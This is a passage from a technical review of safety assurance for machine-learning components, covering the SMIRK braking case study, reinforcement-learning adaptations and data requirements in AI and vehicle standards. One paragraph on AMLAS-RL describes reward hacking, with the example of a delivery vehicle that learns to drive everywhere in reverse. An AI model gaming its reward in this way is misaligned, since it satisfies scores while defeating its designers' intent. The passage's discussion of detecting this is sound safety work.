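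Data requirements contribute to the proof where tests are sparse. If engineers test 20 of the 1,728 combinations, they need a reason to expect similar results in the other 1,708. Evidence that the training data covered those combinations gives them one, and the experiment with handwritten digits supports this reasoning. The argument template by Hawkins and colleagues allows for it by linking the quality of the data to the claim that the model meets its requirements. They compare this with conventional software, where engineers examine the development process as well as the finished program. But the pilot study on uneven data found no simple relation between the amount of data and performance, so engineers who rely on this reasoning should list the combinations they have not tested and explain why they expect the detector to work in each.

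## What have full applications shown?

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied all six stages of AMLAS to a working emergency-braking system and published its requirements, images, code and results. Unlike the stop-sign example and the lane-centring study, the paper reports test results for a finished system, in enough detail for a reader to check which requirements it met. They believe theirs is the first complete application by people who did not write the method, although they invited its developers to give a workshop.

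### SMIRK and its two hazards

SMIRK exists only in a driving simulator. A group of Swedish companies and research institutes built it in a two-year project to help drivers avoid hitting pedestrians on country roads. A simulated radar tracks objects ahead and calculates the time to collision. If this falls below 4 seconds, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. When it finds one, a second network, the anomaly detector, checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data. If it does, and the detection passes a few simple rules, such as that a pedestrian must be on the ground, the car brakes as hard as it can.

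The team limited the ODD to single-lane roads in clear daylight, with speeds up to 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed.

In a workshop, the team identified two hazards. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, the pedestrian may die, but the driver can still brake. If SMIRK brakes for something else, which the team calls ghost braking, the result can also be fatal, and the driver cannot prevent it. One system safety requirement covers both hazards: SMIRK shall begin emergency braking if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.

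The team derived a requirement from the "if" to identify pedestrians whenever the radar reports less than 4 seconds to collision, and one from the "only if" to reject false positives that do not resemble the training data. The second derivation is risky because the anomaly detector measures only resemblance to that data, so it may rate a person in unfamiliar clothes as anomalous as a traffic cone.

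### Where the thresholds came from

The team wrote six performance requirements for objects that the radar has flagged.

| Requirement | Reason for the limit |
|---|---|
| 1. Identify pedestrians within 80 metres with an accuracy of 93% | An example in the AMLAS guidance, checked in a feasibility study and system tests |
| 2. Miss at most 7% within 50 metres | An earlier study of monitors for neural networks |
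| 3. Produce at most 0.1 false positives per 100 images within 80 metres | The same study |
| 4. In 99% of sequences of five images, miss no pedestrian within 80 metres in more than one image | Adapted from the pedestrian-crossing study |
| 5. Place pedestrians within 50 centimetres of their true position | The pedestrian-crossing study |
| 6. Process at least 10 images a second | Faster processing would hardly shorten the braking distance |

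Most of these limits come from other projects, and the team did not calculate any of them from an acceptable rate of accidents. The 93% was only an illustration in the AMLAS guidance. Borg and colleagues say they validated it in tests, but the system they tested found about 98% of pedestrians within 80 metres, so its success does not show that a system with 93% accuracy would be safe. To test that, they would have needed a simulated stand-in that made errors at the permitted rate.

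A limit borrowed from another system can also mean something different in the new one. Gauerhof and colleagues allowed the car called Ego to miss a pedestrian in 1 frame in 5, with a camera that takes 30 images a second. SMIRK borrowed that limit, but its camera takes 10 images a second, so two consecutive misses last 0.2 seconds instead of 0.07. A car at 70 km/h travels almost 4 metres in 0.2 seconds.

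The 4-second limit has better support. It comes from an earlier braking system with a similar design, and the team checked it against braking distances at different speeds. At 70 km/h, the car covers 78 metres in 4 seconds, which fits the 80 metres in the requirements. Braking at 6 m/s², it would need about 32 metres to stop.

Four robustness requirements apply within 50 metres. SMIRK must perform as required in every situation inside the ODD, and must identify pedestrians regardless of their upright pose, size or appearance. The word "upright" narrows the example in the AMLAS guidance, which covers any pose, so SMIRK does not have to recognise someone sitting or lying on the road. The team added the requirements on size and appearance after a formal inspection, in which reviewers from the partner organisations read the specification separately and then compared their findings.

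### One pedestrian per image

The team adapted most of its 20 data requirements from the pedestrian-crossing study. One requirement it added is that no image may contain more than one pedestrian. This matches the ODD, but as a result the tests don't show how SMIRK would respond to two people walking together.

Under the completeness requirements, the data must include pedestrians at distances from 10 to 100 metres, at speeds from standing still to 15 km/h, from every angle and with different levels of occlusion. The team removed the word "sufficient" from the requirements it borrowed, which makes them easier to check. The balance requirements are still vague, because they require a distribution that "ensures AI fairness" by gender and age without giving numbers. The team started from Swedish figures for fatal accidents and raised the share of women. The final data consist of 50% men, 37.5%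 women and 12.5% children, who are all boys because the simulator has no girls.

A traceability matrix has a row for each of the 12 requirements on the component and marks the data requirements that at least partly address it. An empty row would reveal a requirement that no data support, but a mark does not show that the support is adequate. The rows for the four robustness requirements are identical, so the matrix does not distinguish the data needed for different poses from the data needed for different sizes. It also shows requirement 4, on sequences of images, as unrelated to the data, although a detector may miss someone in several consecutive images because the training data contained nobody similar.

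The matrix links the limit on misses within 50 metres to only one data requirement, that the data include every type of pedestrian in the ODD. The simulator supplied eight pedestrian figures, and the team recorded each in 616 scenarios. To keep the three datasets independent, the team put each figure in only one dataset. The development data contain two men and a woman in casual or business clothes. The verification data contain a woman in business clothes, a boy and a male construction worker.

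All eight figures therefore appear somewhere in the data, but the networks were trained on only three, none of them a child or a construction worker. Under the 2021 guidance, each dataset should satisfy the data requirements, and the development data did not. Separating the figures between datasets does usefully make the verification test harder, and the results show how SMIRK performed on unfamiliar figures.

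### What the tests found

Engineers who had not helped develop the model ran the verification tests. The table shows their results for the first four requirements, with and without the anomaly detector.

| Requirement | Limit | Pedestrian detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pedestrians identified within 80 metres | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| 2. Pedestrians missed within 50 metres | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
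| 3. False positives per 100 images within 80 metres | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| 4. Five-image sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

With or without its anomaly detector, SMIRK fails at least one of its four requirements as written, although Borg and colleagues conclude that it meets them all. Requirement 4 is success in 99% of sequences, and the complete system achieved 97.7%. It passed only because the testers allowed failures in 3% of sequences, a change the paper doesn't explain. Without the anomaly detector, the system meets requirement 4 but fails requirement 3.

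The calculation for requirement 1 is also odd. The testers divided correct detections by all images, including those without a pedestrian, so a perfect detector would have scored only 96.3%. It would have failed the requirement if more than 7% of the images had shown no pedestrian. When only images with a pedestrian are counted, the detector alone found 99.9% of pedestrians within 80 metres, and the complete system found 98.0%.

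Requirement 5 was easy to meet. The largest position error was 12.8 centimetres and the median was 1 centimetre. At 80 metres, one pixel of SMIRK's camera covers about 9 centimetres of the scene, so these errors probably concern a pedestrian's position across the image rather than the distance from the car. Requirement 6 was also easy to meet, since the slowest image took 52 milliseconds to process.

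The results by subgroup show the cost of the anomaly detector. They cover all distances, including those beyond the 80-metre limit.

| Group in the verification data | Images | Missed by detector alone | Missed with anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 67,569 | 74 (0.1%) | 87 (0.1%) |
| Man | 67,609 | 54 (0.1%) | 2,600 (3.8%) |
| Child | 67,534 | 4,126 (6.1%) | 4,329 (6.4%) |
| Running pedestrians | 56,846 | 716 (1.3%) | 1,882 (3.3%) |
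| Pedestrians at the edge of the image | 1,031 | 165 (16%) | 226 (22%) |

Borg and colleagues call children the most troublesome group, though most of the missed children were more than 80 metres away, where they fill very few pixels. Within 80 metres, the complete system missed children in only 0.6% of images.

SMIRK did much worse at detecting the construction worker at close range. The anomaly detector raised the number of images in which SMIRK missed him from 54 to 2,600, and the published totals imply that at least 2,591 of these misses occurred within 50 metres. He appears in roughly 29,000 images at that distance, so SMIRK missed him in about 9% of them, above the 7% limit in requirement 2. This failure is not visible in the overall result of 3.2%. Borg and colleagues do not discuss the failure, but a likely cause is that his work clothes did not resemble anything in the development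 data.

One of SMIRK's rules makes such errors more dangerous. Once the anomaly detector rejects an object, SMIRK ignores that object for the rest of the encounter, whatever later images show. This prevents a rejected traffic cone from triggering the brakes later, but it also means that one mistaken rejection of a pedestrian can disable emergency braking for that person.

On the verification data, the anomaly detector cut false positives within 80 metres from 330 to 23 but added 2,762 misses. The ratio would be different on a road, because 97% of the test images contained a pedestrian. Some extra misses may be acceptable, since a driver can respond to a missed pedestrian but not to ghost braking. However, the team set no rule for how many misses it would accept to prevent one false positive.

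About half of the 330 false positives were children the detector had found but drawn a poorly fitting box around, and the rest were pyramids. The tests counted a detection as correct only if its IoU was at least 0.5, so the poorly fitting boxes counted as false positives even though braking would have been right. Counting only the pyramids gives roughly 0.10 false positives per 100 images, close to the limit. On the internal test data, though, the rate was about four times the limit and almost all the false positives were cones and spheres, so the detector did need some protection against unfamiliar objects.

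### Two collisions in 25 drives

The team then tested the whole car in 25 scenarios with pedestrians. They selected these with the pairwise method, because combining all the chosen positions, speeds, angles and pedestrian figures would have produced 2,430. SMIRK began braking in all 25 as soon as the radar gave the signal, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two.

In one collision, the pedestrian started 15 metres ahead, and the car slowed from 11 m/s to 3.1 m/s before the impact. In the other, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which slowed only from 16 m/s to 15.99 m/s before the impact. If the car had braked at 6 m/s² from the start, with the runner approaching at 3 m/s, it would have slowed to about 8 m/s. Borg and colleagues say only that the braking barely reduced the speed. The cause may lie outside the ML component, for example in a late signal from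 the radar.

Both drives counted as successes because the requirement is to begin braking when a collision is imminent, with no limit on the speed at impact. If it had also limited that speed, the team would have had to investigate why the second car hardly slowed.

These tests could easily have missed the problem with the construction worker. He appeared in four of the 25 scenarios, and the team repeated each one once with small random changes, for a total of eight drives. If SMIRK did not respond to him at any point in 9% of encounters, all eight drives would still succeed about 47% of the time.

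SMIRK did not brake for any of the simple shapes in the system tests. But the simulated radar gave all pedestrians one signature and all shapes a different one, and the team acknowledges that more realistic signatures might have changed the results.

### What the team found difficult

Even for such a small ODD, the safety case was large, with 34 documents and other items of evidence. The team found AMLAS compatible with the road-vehicle standard ISO 21448. ISO 21448 helped them analyse the whole system, and AMLAS specified what evidence to produce for the ML component. They could also start using AMLAS after building a prototype and still apply what they had learned from it.

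Simulation made it easy to create pedestrians at every required distance, whereas JAAD's real videos did not cover them all. But a simulated road contains only what someone adds to it. Real videos include negative examples such as signposts, animals and shadows, which a detector can learn to ignore. SMIRK's development data had few negative examples besides empty roads and cylinders. Borg and colleagues consider it an open question how to write data requirements for such examples.

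The measures also confused team members new to object detection, who could not see how a detected pedestrian could be a false positive. The team spent considerable time agreeing on definitions, and eventually used "false positive" only for the model and "ghost braking" only for the car.

Choosing the best model also required a judgement about safety. The software's default score gives 90% of the weight to an average over ten levels of box overlap, most of them stricter than the 0.5 that SMIRK needed. The team used average precision at 0.5 instead, because a simple score is easier to explain in a safety case. They considered scores that include fairness but did not use one. Scoring each model partly on its worst result for any type of pedestrian might have exposed problems like the construction worker's sooner, if the data used to choose the model included enough types.

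The team needed several attempts to develop the anomaly detector. When given the whole image, it could recognise nightfall or heavy fog but not a strange object, because the background outweighed the object. The team got better results by cropping the image to the detected object and stretching it to the average proportions of a pedestrian. Even then, it was unreliable at close range, so they switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away.

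Some obstacles were legal. Companies were reluctant to attach their names to anything that might make them liable, and the project removed most of the records of which partner had done what. Borg and colleagues accept that this weakens their study. A safety case depends partly on knowing who did the work and who checked it, so a commercial project could not easily remove those records.

### York's own applications

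The pedestrian-crossing study appeared before AMLAS and involved York researchers who went on to write that guidance. Borg and colleagues describe the study as a demonstration of parts of the method. Its most visible result is its influence on later work such as SMIRK, which reuses its requirements on position and labels and adapts many of the others. Agreement between the two projects is therefore not independent evidence that the requirements are right.

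Paterson and colleagues (2025) describe two further applications. Hawkins and others applied all of AMLAS to a system that uses satellite data to warn of wildfires. As with SMIRK, they had to control two opposite hazards: missing a real emergency and reporting a false one. Paterson and colleagues write that Hawkins and others traced both hazards through every stage, but their summary includes no thresholds, data requirements or test results.

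The two errors need separate limits here too. Suppose, with invented numbers, a satellite checks 100,000 areas a day and ten contain a fire. A false alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about 100 false alarms a day, ten for every fire, and firefighters might begin to ignore the alarms. Engineers therefore need to know how rare fires are and how people will respond to alarms before they can set the false alarm rate.

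The other application is the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for intensive-care patients with sepsis. Festor and colleagues found the first two stages of AMLAS the hardest. Unlike the presence of a stop sign, the right dose for a patient with sepsis is uncertain even to specialists, so the team could not simply set a minimum accuracy.

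Clinicians, ML developers and safety engineers worked together to define unsafe treatment scenarios and determine how the model's recommendations could contribute to them. To control this hazard, they then set specific requirements and constraints, some of which applied to how the model learned. This approach doesn't require experts to agree on the best dose for every patient, only on which treatments are dangerous. However, a model can avoid all the listed scenarios and still recommend something harmful. Paterson and colleagues' account includes no figures for how often the system gave unsafe advice before or after the constraints were added.

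They also report that AMLAS has supported guidance for defence, health care and road vehicles. This shows that organisations find it useful as a reference, but it isn't evidence that AMLAS makes systems safer. SMIRK is the only application they describe as an independent evaluation.

### When the model creates its own data

The AI Clinician uses reinforcement learning. Imrie and colleagues adapt AMLAS to such models in AMLAS-RL, which they demonstrate on the simulated delivery vehicle with its obstacle and unsafe zones.

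AMLAS-RL replaces the three datasets with three plans because a reinforcement learner produces its data during training. Developers cannot collect and check that data beforehand, as they can in supervised learning. Each action the learner takes affects what its sensors detect next. If the vehicle learns early on to turn left, for example, it will gather little experience of what happens on the right.

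| Dataset in AMLAS | Replacement in AMLAS-RL | Plan for the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Development data | Training plan | 500 attempts with objects in random positions, each ending at the goal, in a collision or after 500 timesteps |
| Internal test data | Internal test plan | 1,000 random trials |
| Verification data | Verification plan, which developers may not see | 500 random trials, 250 that start close to the obstacle, and a mathematical model based on 5,000 more |

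Here the four properties of data apply to how the vehicle gains experience. The simulator must reproduce the real vehicle's movements (accuracy), produce sensor readings that resemble those of the real sensors (relevance), and cover the operating environment (completeness). The training plan must encourage the vehicle to explore and to return to situations where it needs more practice (balance).

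These are sensible translations, but Imrie and colleagues do not turn them into measurable data requirements for the vehicle. Random positions make varied experience likely but do not guarantee it. The reward also influences where the vehicle goes, and developers design the reward in Stage 4, after writing the training plan. Imrie and colleagues plan to study this overlap between the stages. Meanwhile, developers could record the situations the vehicle encountered in training and compare them with the operating environment.

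The verification team's mathematical model is a Markov chain. Each state describes a moment in the mission using only a few facts, such as the remaining energy and the distance to the obstacle. The model contains an estimated probability of moving from each state to the next, and software uses these probabilities to calculate how likely a mission is to succeed. The table compares all the results.

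| Measure | Requirement | Internal test | Random verification | Starting near the obstacle | Mathematical model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reach the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average timesteps in unsafe zones | At most 20 in a mission | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Missions with a collision | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The vehicle appears to pass except when it starts near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues conclude that it fails the first two requirements in that case, and they advise returning to Stage 3. This is a good argument for a verification plan that developers cannot see, because the vehicle would have passed on the random tests alone.

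Their evidence from the random trials is weaker than they suggest. A success rate of 60.2% in 1,000 trials has a 95% confidence interval of about 57% to 63%. The vehicle would have had to succeed in about 62.5% of trials to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 60%. The 57.6% from 250 trials likewise does not prove that the true rate near the obstacle is below 60%.

The second requirement limits the time spent in unsafe zones on each mission, but the testers reported only averages. If a third of missions spent 48 timesteps in these zones and the rest spent none, the average would be 16, and a third of the deliveries would be at serious risk. The testers needed to count the missions that spent more than 20 timesteps there.

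The published formulas also contain mistakes. State 2 stands for a collision and state 3 for reaching the goal, but the formula for the first requirement specifies reaching state 2 with a probability of at least 0.6. Read literally, this requires a collision on most missions. The reward formula subtracts a penalty that is already negative, so a collision would increase the vehicle's reward. The results suggest that the program was correct, but an assessor who relied on the document would be checking the wrong properties. The evidence should therefore include a comparison of the formulas with the code.

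Even a correct reward formula can lead to reward hacking, in which a model scores well without behaving as its designers intended. Imrie and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that learns to drive everywhere in reverse, which could be dangerous depending on how it carries its load. The three requirements would not prohibit this. The team planned to detect such behaviour by recording whole sequences of actions in Stage 6, but the vehicle failed verification and never reached that stage.

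Imrie and colleagues also describe a 2024 safety case by Sivakumar, Belle and others for a reinforcement-learning component on the Quanser QCar, a physical vehicle. The project drew on AMLAS and SMIRK, but it applied only three of AMLAS's six stages, and did so after the component had been built. Assessors can still find faults in a finished component, but the safety requirements come too late to guide its training.

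### Language models

Paterson and colleagues explicitly exclude generative AI, including large language models, and write that their work mainly concerns traditional components such as image classifiers. In their plans for extending AMLAS, they mention reinforcement learning, unsupervised tasks, graph neural networks and systems that combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning, but not language models.

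None of the applications described here uses a language model. The closest related work is *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, which covers driving models that combine vision, language and action. It mentions AMLAS but does not apply the six stages.

Stage 3 would be especially hard for a company that builds a product on someone else's language model. The company usually cannot inspect the original training data, so it could not show that those data were relevant, complete, accurate or balanced. SMIRK's developers, by contrast, trained their detector from scratch and could describe every image it had learned from. The company could apply data requirements to its own additional training and test data, but its safety case would then depend much more heavily on testing.

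### With and without the method

None of these studies compares systems built with AMLAS to similar systems built without it. Paterson and colleagues' ongoing case studies can show where engineers struggle, but not how many dangerous faults the method prevents.

A direct comparison would be expensive because several teams would have to develop the same component from the same allocated requirements, some with AMLAS and some with their usual methods. Independent testers would then count the remaining faults. The teams would need similar skills and budgets, and each method would need more than one team, because differences between teams could easily outweigh any effect of the method. A cheaper experiment would be to give engineers a safety case with known faults, such as the changed limit in SMIRK's requirement 4, and test whether those who used the AMLAS templates found more of them.

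## What do standards and regulations require?

None of the main standards or regulations sets a minimum recall for a pedestrian detector or a minimum number of images. They mostly govern what developers must write down, justify and check, and few of them are law.

The differences are easiest to see in an example. Suppose the makers of Ego, whose ODD so far covers only daylight, want the car to drive itself at night on lit streets. A testable requirement might be that the detector shall find at least 95% of pedestrians 50 metres away where the street lighting is between 5 and 20 lux. By the earlier calculation, testers could show this with 95% confidence if the detector found all of 59 independent pedestrians, or missed only one of 93.

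### Article 10 of the AI Act

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, which is binding law, requires training, validation and testing data for high-risk systems to be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" in view of the system's intended purpose. The allowance for what is possible covers only errors and completeness, so the data must be relevant and sufficiently representative regardless. The European Commission's 2021 proposal had no such allowance. Companies objected that no large dataset is free of errors, and legislators softened the text.

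Article 10 does not apply directly to Ego, because the Act leaves cars and aircraft to their own safety laws. But the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new rules under those laws. A roadside camera that holds the traffic lights at red while someone is still crossing, however, would probably count as a safety component in the management of road traffic, which the Act lists as a high-risk use.

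If the crossing is open all night, a dataset without night-time pedestrians is hardly representative for the camera's purpose. The developer must also identify gaps in the data, decide how to address them, and take account of the place where the system will operate. But the Act does not specify a number of images or a minimum recall. A developer with 50 night-time pedestrians in its dataset and one with 5,000 could both claim to have enough, and an assessor would have to judge their reasons.

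*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as the roadside camera, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

### ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles

For Ego, the most relevant document is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles* (2024), which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in December. It applies to safety-related systems that use AI in series-production vehicles other than mopeds. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue with less consensus than a full standard needs. Its requirements use the word "shall", but they bind only companies that claim to conform to it or accept it in a contract.

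Richard Hawkins of York, who co-wrote AMLAS, lists many of these requirements in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (2025), a guide for the British standards body BSI. According to the guide, developers must trace each refined requirement either to something outside the component, such as an allocated safety requirement, or to a possible cause of failure inside it. They must also justify the claim that the refined requirements are enough to achieve the allocated ones, a step the stop-sign example leaves out.

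The specification treats a dataset as something engineers develop in its own right, with requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance. Developers must analyse each dataset for insufficiencies that could violate a safety requirement, and write dataset requirements that prevent or reduce them. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes how guide words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" can prompt this analysis, and gives missing night-time pedestrians as an example of an insufficiency. The table shows what Ego's developers might write.

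| Step in ISO/PAS 8800 | Possible entry for night driving |
|---|---|
| Input space | Streets lit to between 5 and 20 lux |
| AI safety requirement | Find at least 95% of pedestrians 50 metres away in that range |
| Dataset safety analysis | No pedestrians at night; less variety of clothing at night than by day; wrong labels, such as dusk recorded as night |
| Dataset requirement | At least 93 different pedestrians at night in the test data, on streets that do not appear in the training data |
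| Pass or fail criterion | At most one of the 93 missed |
| Report to the vehicle's engineers | The light levels at which the detector falls short |

The requirement in the last row may matter most for safety. When a component meets its requirements in only part of the input space, its developers must report this to the team responsible for the vehicle. If the detector failed below 10 lux, the vehicle's engineers could keep the car from driving itself on darker streets, even if the developers never managed to improve the model.

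### Numbers in the illustrations

ISO/PAS 8800 does not contain the numbers in the table. ISO considers it impossible to give detailed requirements for achieving an acceptably low risk, because AI has so many uses in vehicles and the technology changes so fast. The specification instead offers principles for a safety argument specific to each project. It has a clause on metrics and threshold design and an annex of typical performance metrics, but developers choose the limits.

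Engineers looking for numbers therefore turn to worked examples, which need as much care as those in AMLAS. The BSI guide reuses the stop-sign example and its thresholds, but its version of SR2 is worse than the one in the 2025 journal paper because it is ambiguous. Where no stop sign exists, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". Hawkins presumably means that the detector must correctly report no sign in more than 99% of these frames. But the sentence can also be read as forbidding only false detection rates above 99%, which would allow a detector to report a stop sign in 98% of frames that have none.

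The guide also changes DR4 to require equal numbers of every sign in the British traffic sign regulations of 2016. The example data contain 43 classes of German signs, far fewer than the regulations prescribe. Hawkins describes merging rare classes and discarding surplus images as remedies, but neither can add the missing images of British signs.

Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, who work at the chip company Qualcomm, want to turn the specification's properties into measurable limits. They criticise existing standards for offering only high-level guidance. Their own examples are measurable, but they don't ensure much:

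- The real-world test data shall include at least 2,200 frames. At 30 frames a second, 73 seconds of driving would be enough.
- The training and validation data for one task shall include at least 10,000 images, all fully annotated. Ten thousand images of empty roads at noon would comply.
- Annotated pedestrians shall be at most 70% hidden. A dataset in which everyone is fully visible would comply.

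Reviewers are supposed to confirm that 10,000 images are statistically adequate for the operational design domain (ODD), but Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues show no calculation to support that number. A count can support a claim about night driving only if it is the number of different people pictured at night.

In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, another Qualcomm team (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) derives requirements for a component that decides whether a car is on a road where hands-off driving is allowed. A car on an ordinary road beside a motorway might wrongly offer to steer itself, and the driver might accept. ISO 26262 gives this hazard its lowest rating, "quality management", which calls for no special safety measures because the driver remains responsible. The team argues that such components still need a safety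 analysis under ISO 21448 and, if they contain AI, requirements under ISO/PAS 8800. The argument is convincing, because a driver who has let go of the wheel is poorly placed to correct the mistake.

Their derivation draws on desired properties of the model, hazard analysis, known weaknesses, and measures on board the car and outside it. It ends in nine requirements, which they offer as a proof of concept. Several of the limits do not fit together:

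- The component must classify the road correctly at least 99% of the time, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. If it classifies the road five times a second, ten hours contain 180,000 classifications. The 99% limit allows 1,800 errors and the other limit allows one.
- If confidence falls below 0.80 at any instant, the car must alert the driver and slow down. If it stays below 0.75 for 100 milliseconds, the car must enter a milder "degraded" mode. But the stricter response would already have begun.
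- The component must keep its accuracy when the GPS position is wrong by up to 5 metres, but recalibration starts only above 10 metres. No accuracy requirement covers the range between.

Another gap is that the 99% accuracy requirement applies to "day/night" conditions together. If 90% of the tests took place by day with an accuracy of 99.8%, the component could pass with an accuracy of only 92% at night, because the average would be 99.02%. A separate requirement limits differences in accuracy to 2% between urban, suburban and rural areas and between wet and dry roads, but not between day and night.

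Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues propose a way to check the limits: developers would estimate the remaining risk from tests, compare it with a target such as one undesired event per million kilometres, and tighten the requirements if the risk were too high. At 100 km/h, one false classification in ten hours is one per 1,000 kilometres, so meeting that target would mean that at most 1 in 1,000 false classifications led to an undesired event. That may be achievable, but somebody would have to estimate how often drivers accept a wrong offer without noticing.

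### Aviation proposals and drafts

In aviation, the documents closest to this step were still guidance, proposals and drafts in 2026. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, published the second issue of its guidance, a concept paper, in 2024. Under this guidance, an applicant for approval defines the ODD, derives data quality requirements from it, and verifies the data against them. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence*, an announcement about a research project on approving ML, lists the project's three subjects as representative data, generalisation and robustness. The project's findings contributed to the second issue of the concept paper.

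The concept paper treats completeness and representativeness as separate properties. A complete dataset sufficiently covers the whole ODD, and in a representative dataset the main characteristics are distributed as they are in operation. Suppose a camera on a taxiing aircraft has to detect ground crew walking on the apron, and 5% of taxiing happens at night. A representative set of 2,000 images would include about 100 taken at night, but these might be too few for completeness, which would require covering every light level, distance and kind of clothing. The applicant would have to specify both properties, with tolerances, and explain how the data satisfy them.

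EASA has since proposed more formal specifications in response to the part of the AI Act that contains Article 10. It published the proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 (Czech Civil Aviation Authority, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). In a presentation that month, EASA listed its own objectives alongside the Act's duties, which include examining data for biases likely to affect people's health and safety. An apron camera's dataset would have such a bias if everyone photographed at night wore a reflective jacket.

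EASA's proposed requirements will not be binding until the EU adopts rules based on them. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the consultation was to last three months and that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the requirements as independent of any particular technology, so they are unlikely to specify the recall required of one kind of detector.

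Industry is writing its own standard. EUROCAE, a European body for aviation standards, and its American counterpart SAE International formed a joint committee on AI in 2019. Their document, numbered both ED-324 and ARP6983, covers the development and assurance of aircraft systems that use ML. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August and September 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for a meeting with American regulators that August, gave June 2026 as the committee's target for publication.

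EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published that same month, still lists ED-324 among the standards under development. EUROCAE is targeting June 2027 for two later reports, one of supporting information and one on reinforcement learning. An applicant can use the draft of ED-324 to prepare, but its wording may change. The final version will still be an industry standard, useful for certification only once a regulator accepts it as a way to comply.

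### General standards on safety and data

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI in safety functions, applies to any industry. It classifies each use of AI by its role in the system, and each technology by how well existing safety standards can deal with it. For Class I technology, an existing standard such as ISO 26262 is sufficient. Class II needs additional measures, and for Class III no adequate set of measures is known. A neural network that detects pedestrians at night would probably belong in Class II, so its developers would have to identify the properties it needs and the methods for showing that it has them.

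A technical report can contain information and advice, but not requirements. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) therefore began work on a technical specification, TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. Developers would be able to claim conformity with it, but like ISO/PAS 8800, it would be voluntary unless a law or contract made it compulsory.

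The ISO/IEC 5259 series, most of it published in 2024, is about data quality for analytics and ML. Its parts cover terminology, measures, management, processes and governance. The part on measures is the most useful for writing data requirements because it gives formulas for properties such as completeness, balance, diversity and representativeness. It does not set general thresholds for these properties. Ego's developers could use it to choose a measure of diversity for light levels, but they would have to choose and justify the threshold themselves.

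They would also have to choose the right measure. Completeness in this series mainly concerns missing values and labels. If 9,500 of 10,000 images have a recorded light level, the completeness of that feature is 0.95. If all 10,000 have one, it is 1.00, even if every entry is "daylight" and the dataset contains no night images.

### The NHS guidance

NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*, last edited in February 2023, is a supplement to AMLAS from England's health service. It is for manufacturers who already know the method. They don't have to use AMLAS, but they must follow DCB0129, a standard on clinical risk management for manufacturers of health IT. A companion standard, DCB0160, applies to the health organisations that deploy the product. NHS Digital's *Guidance on Clinical Safety requirements* describes compliance with both standards as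 mandatory under the Health and Social Care Act 2012.

Suppose a camera on a dimly lit hospital ward has to detect a patient getting up at night and call a nurse. This is the closest hospital equivalent to detecting a pedestrian in the dark. Under the guidance, clinicians would help describe the ward, write the requirements and judge the data, because engineers may not know how dark a ward is at night or how few nurses are on duty. The manufacturer would have to justify the balance between missed patients and false alarms. NHS Digital gives no figure for this balance, on the grounds that no single answer fits every clinical use.

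According to the guidance, a high score is also unlikely to hold for rare conditions if the dataset has too few examples of them. The same applies to patients who walk with a frame, whom the camera might seldom have recorded at night. Historical data from the same hospital are not a safe remedy, because changes in staff, equipment, procedures and patients leave biases in the records.

The most concrete addition to AMLAS is a requirement about data drift, which is a change in the data between training and use. Manufacturers set the requirement in Stage 2 and show in Stage 6 that the system meets it. For the ward camera, they might require a warning when light levels move outside the range in the training data, for instance after the hospital replaces its lamps. A small inconsistency in the supplement could lead manufacturers to file the evidence in different places. The summary table assigns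 it to part S6.2 of the Stage 6 argument, but the text assigns it to S6.4.

NHS Digital also allows for "soft constraints", such as trust or interpretability, which teams may have to judge by largely qualitative criteria. Hawkins and colleagues include such properties only where they affect safety. Trust could qualify, because a nurse who doesn't trust the camera may ignore its alarms. The manufacturer would still need to say what evidence would show that nurses trust it enough.

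### One word, several meanings

A dataset that is complete under one of these documents may not be complete under the others. The table applies each meaning of completeness to a dataset with only daylight images, for a system that will also operate at night.

| Document | Meaning of "complete" | Is the daylight dataset complete? |
|---|---|---|
| AMLAS | The data cover the dimensions of variation and their combinations | No, if light is one of the dimensions |
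| ISO/PAS 8800 | All required elements, including metadata, have values, and the data cover the input space, safety-critical scenarios and plausible disturbances | No |
| EASA's concept paper | The data sufficiently cover the ODD, as specified in the data quality requirements | No |
| ISO/IEC 5259 | No expected values or labels are missing | Yes, if every record is filled in |
| AI Act, Article 10 | Not defined; complete as far as possible for the intended purpose | Probably not, though the developer may argue about what was possible |

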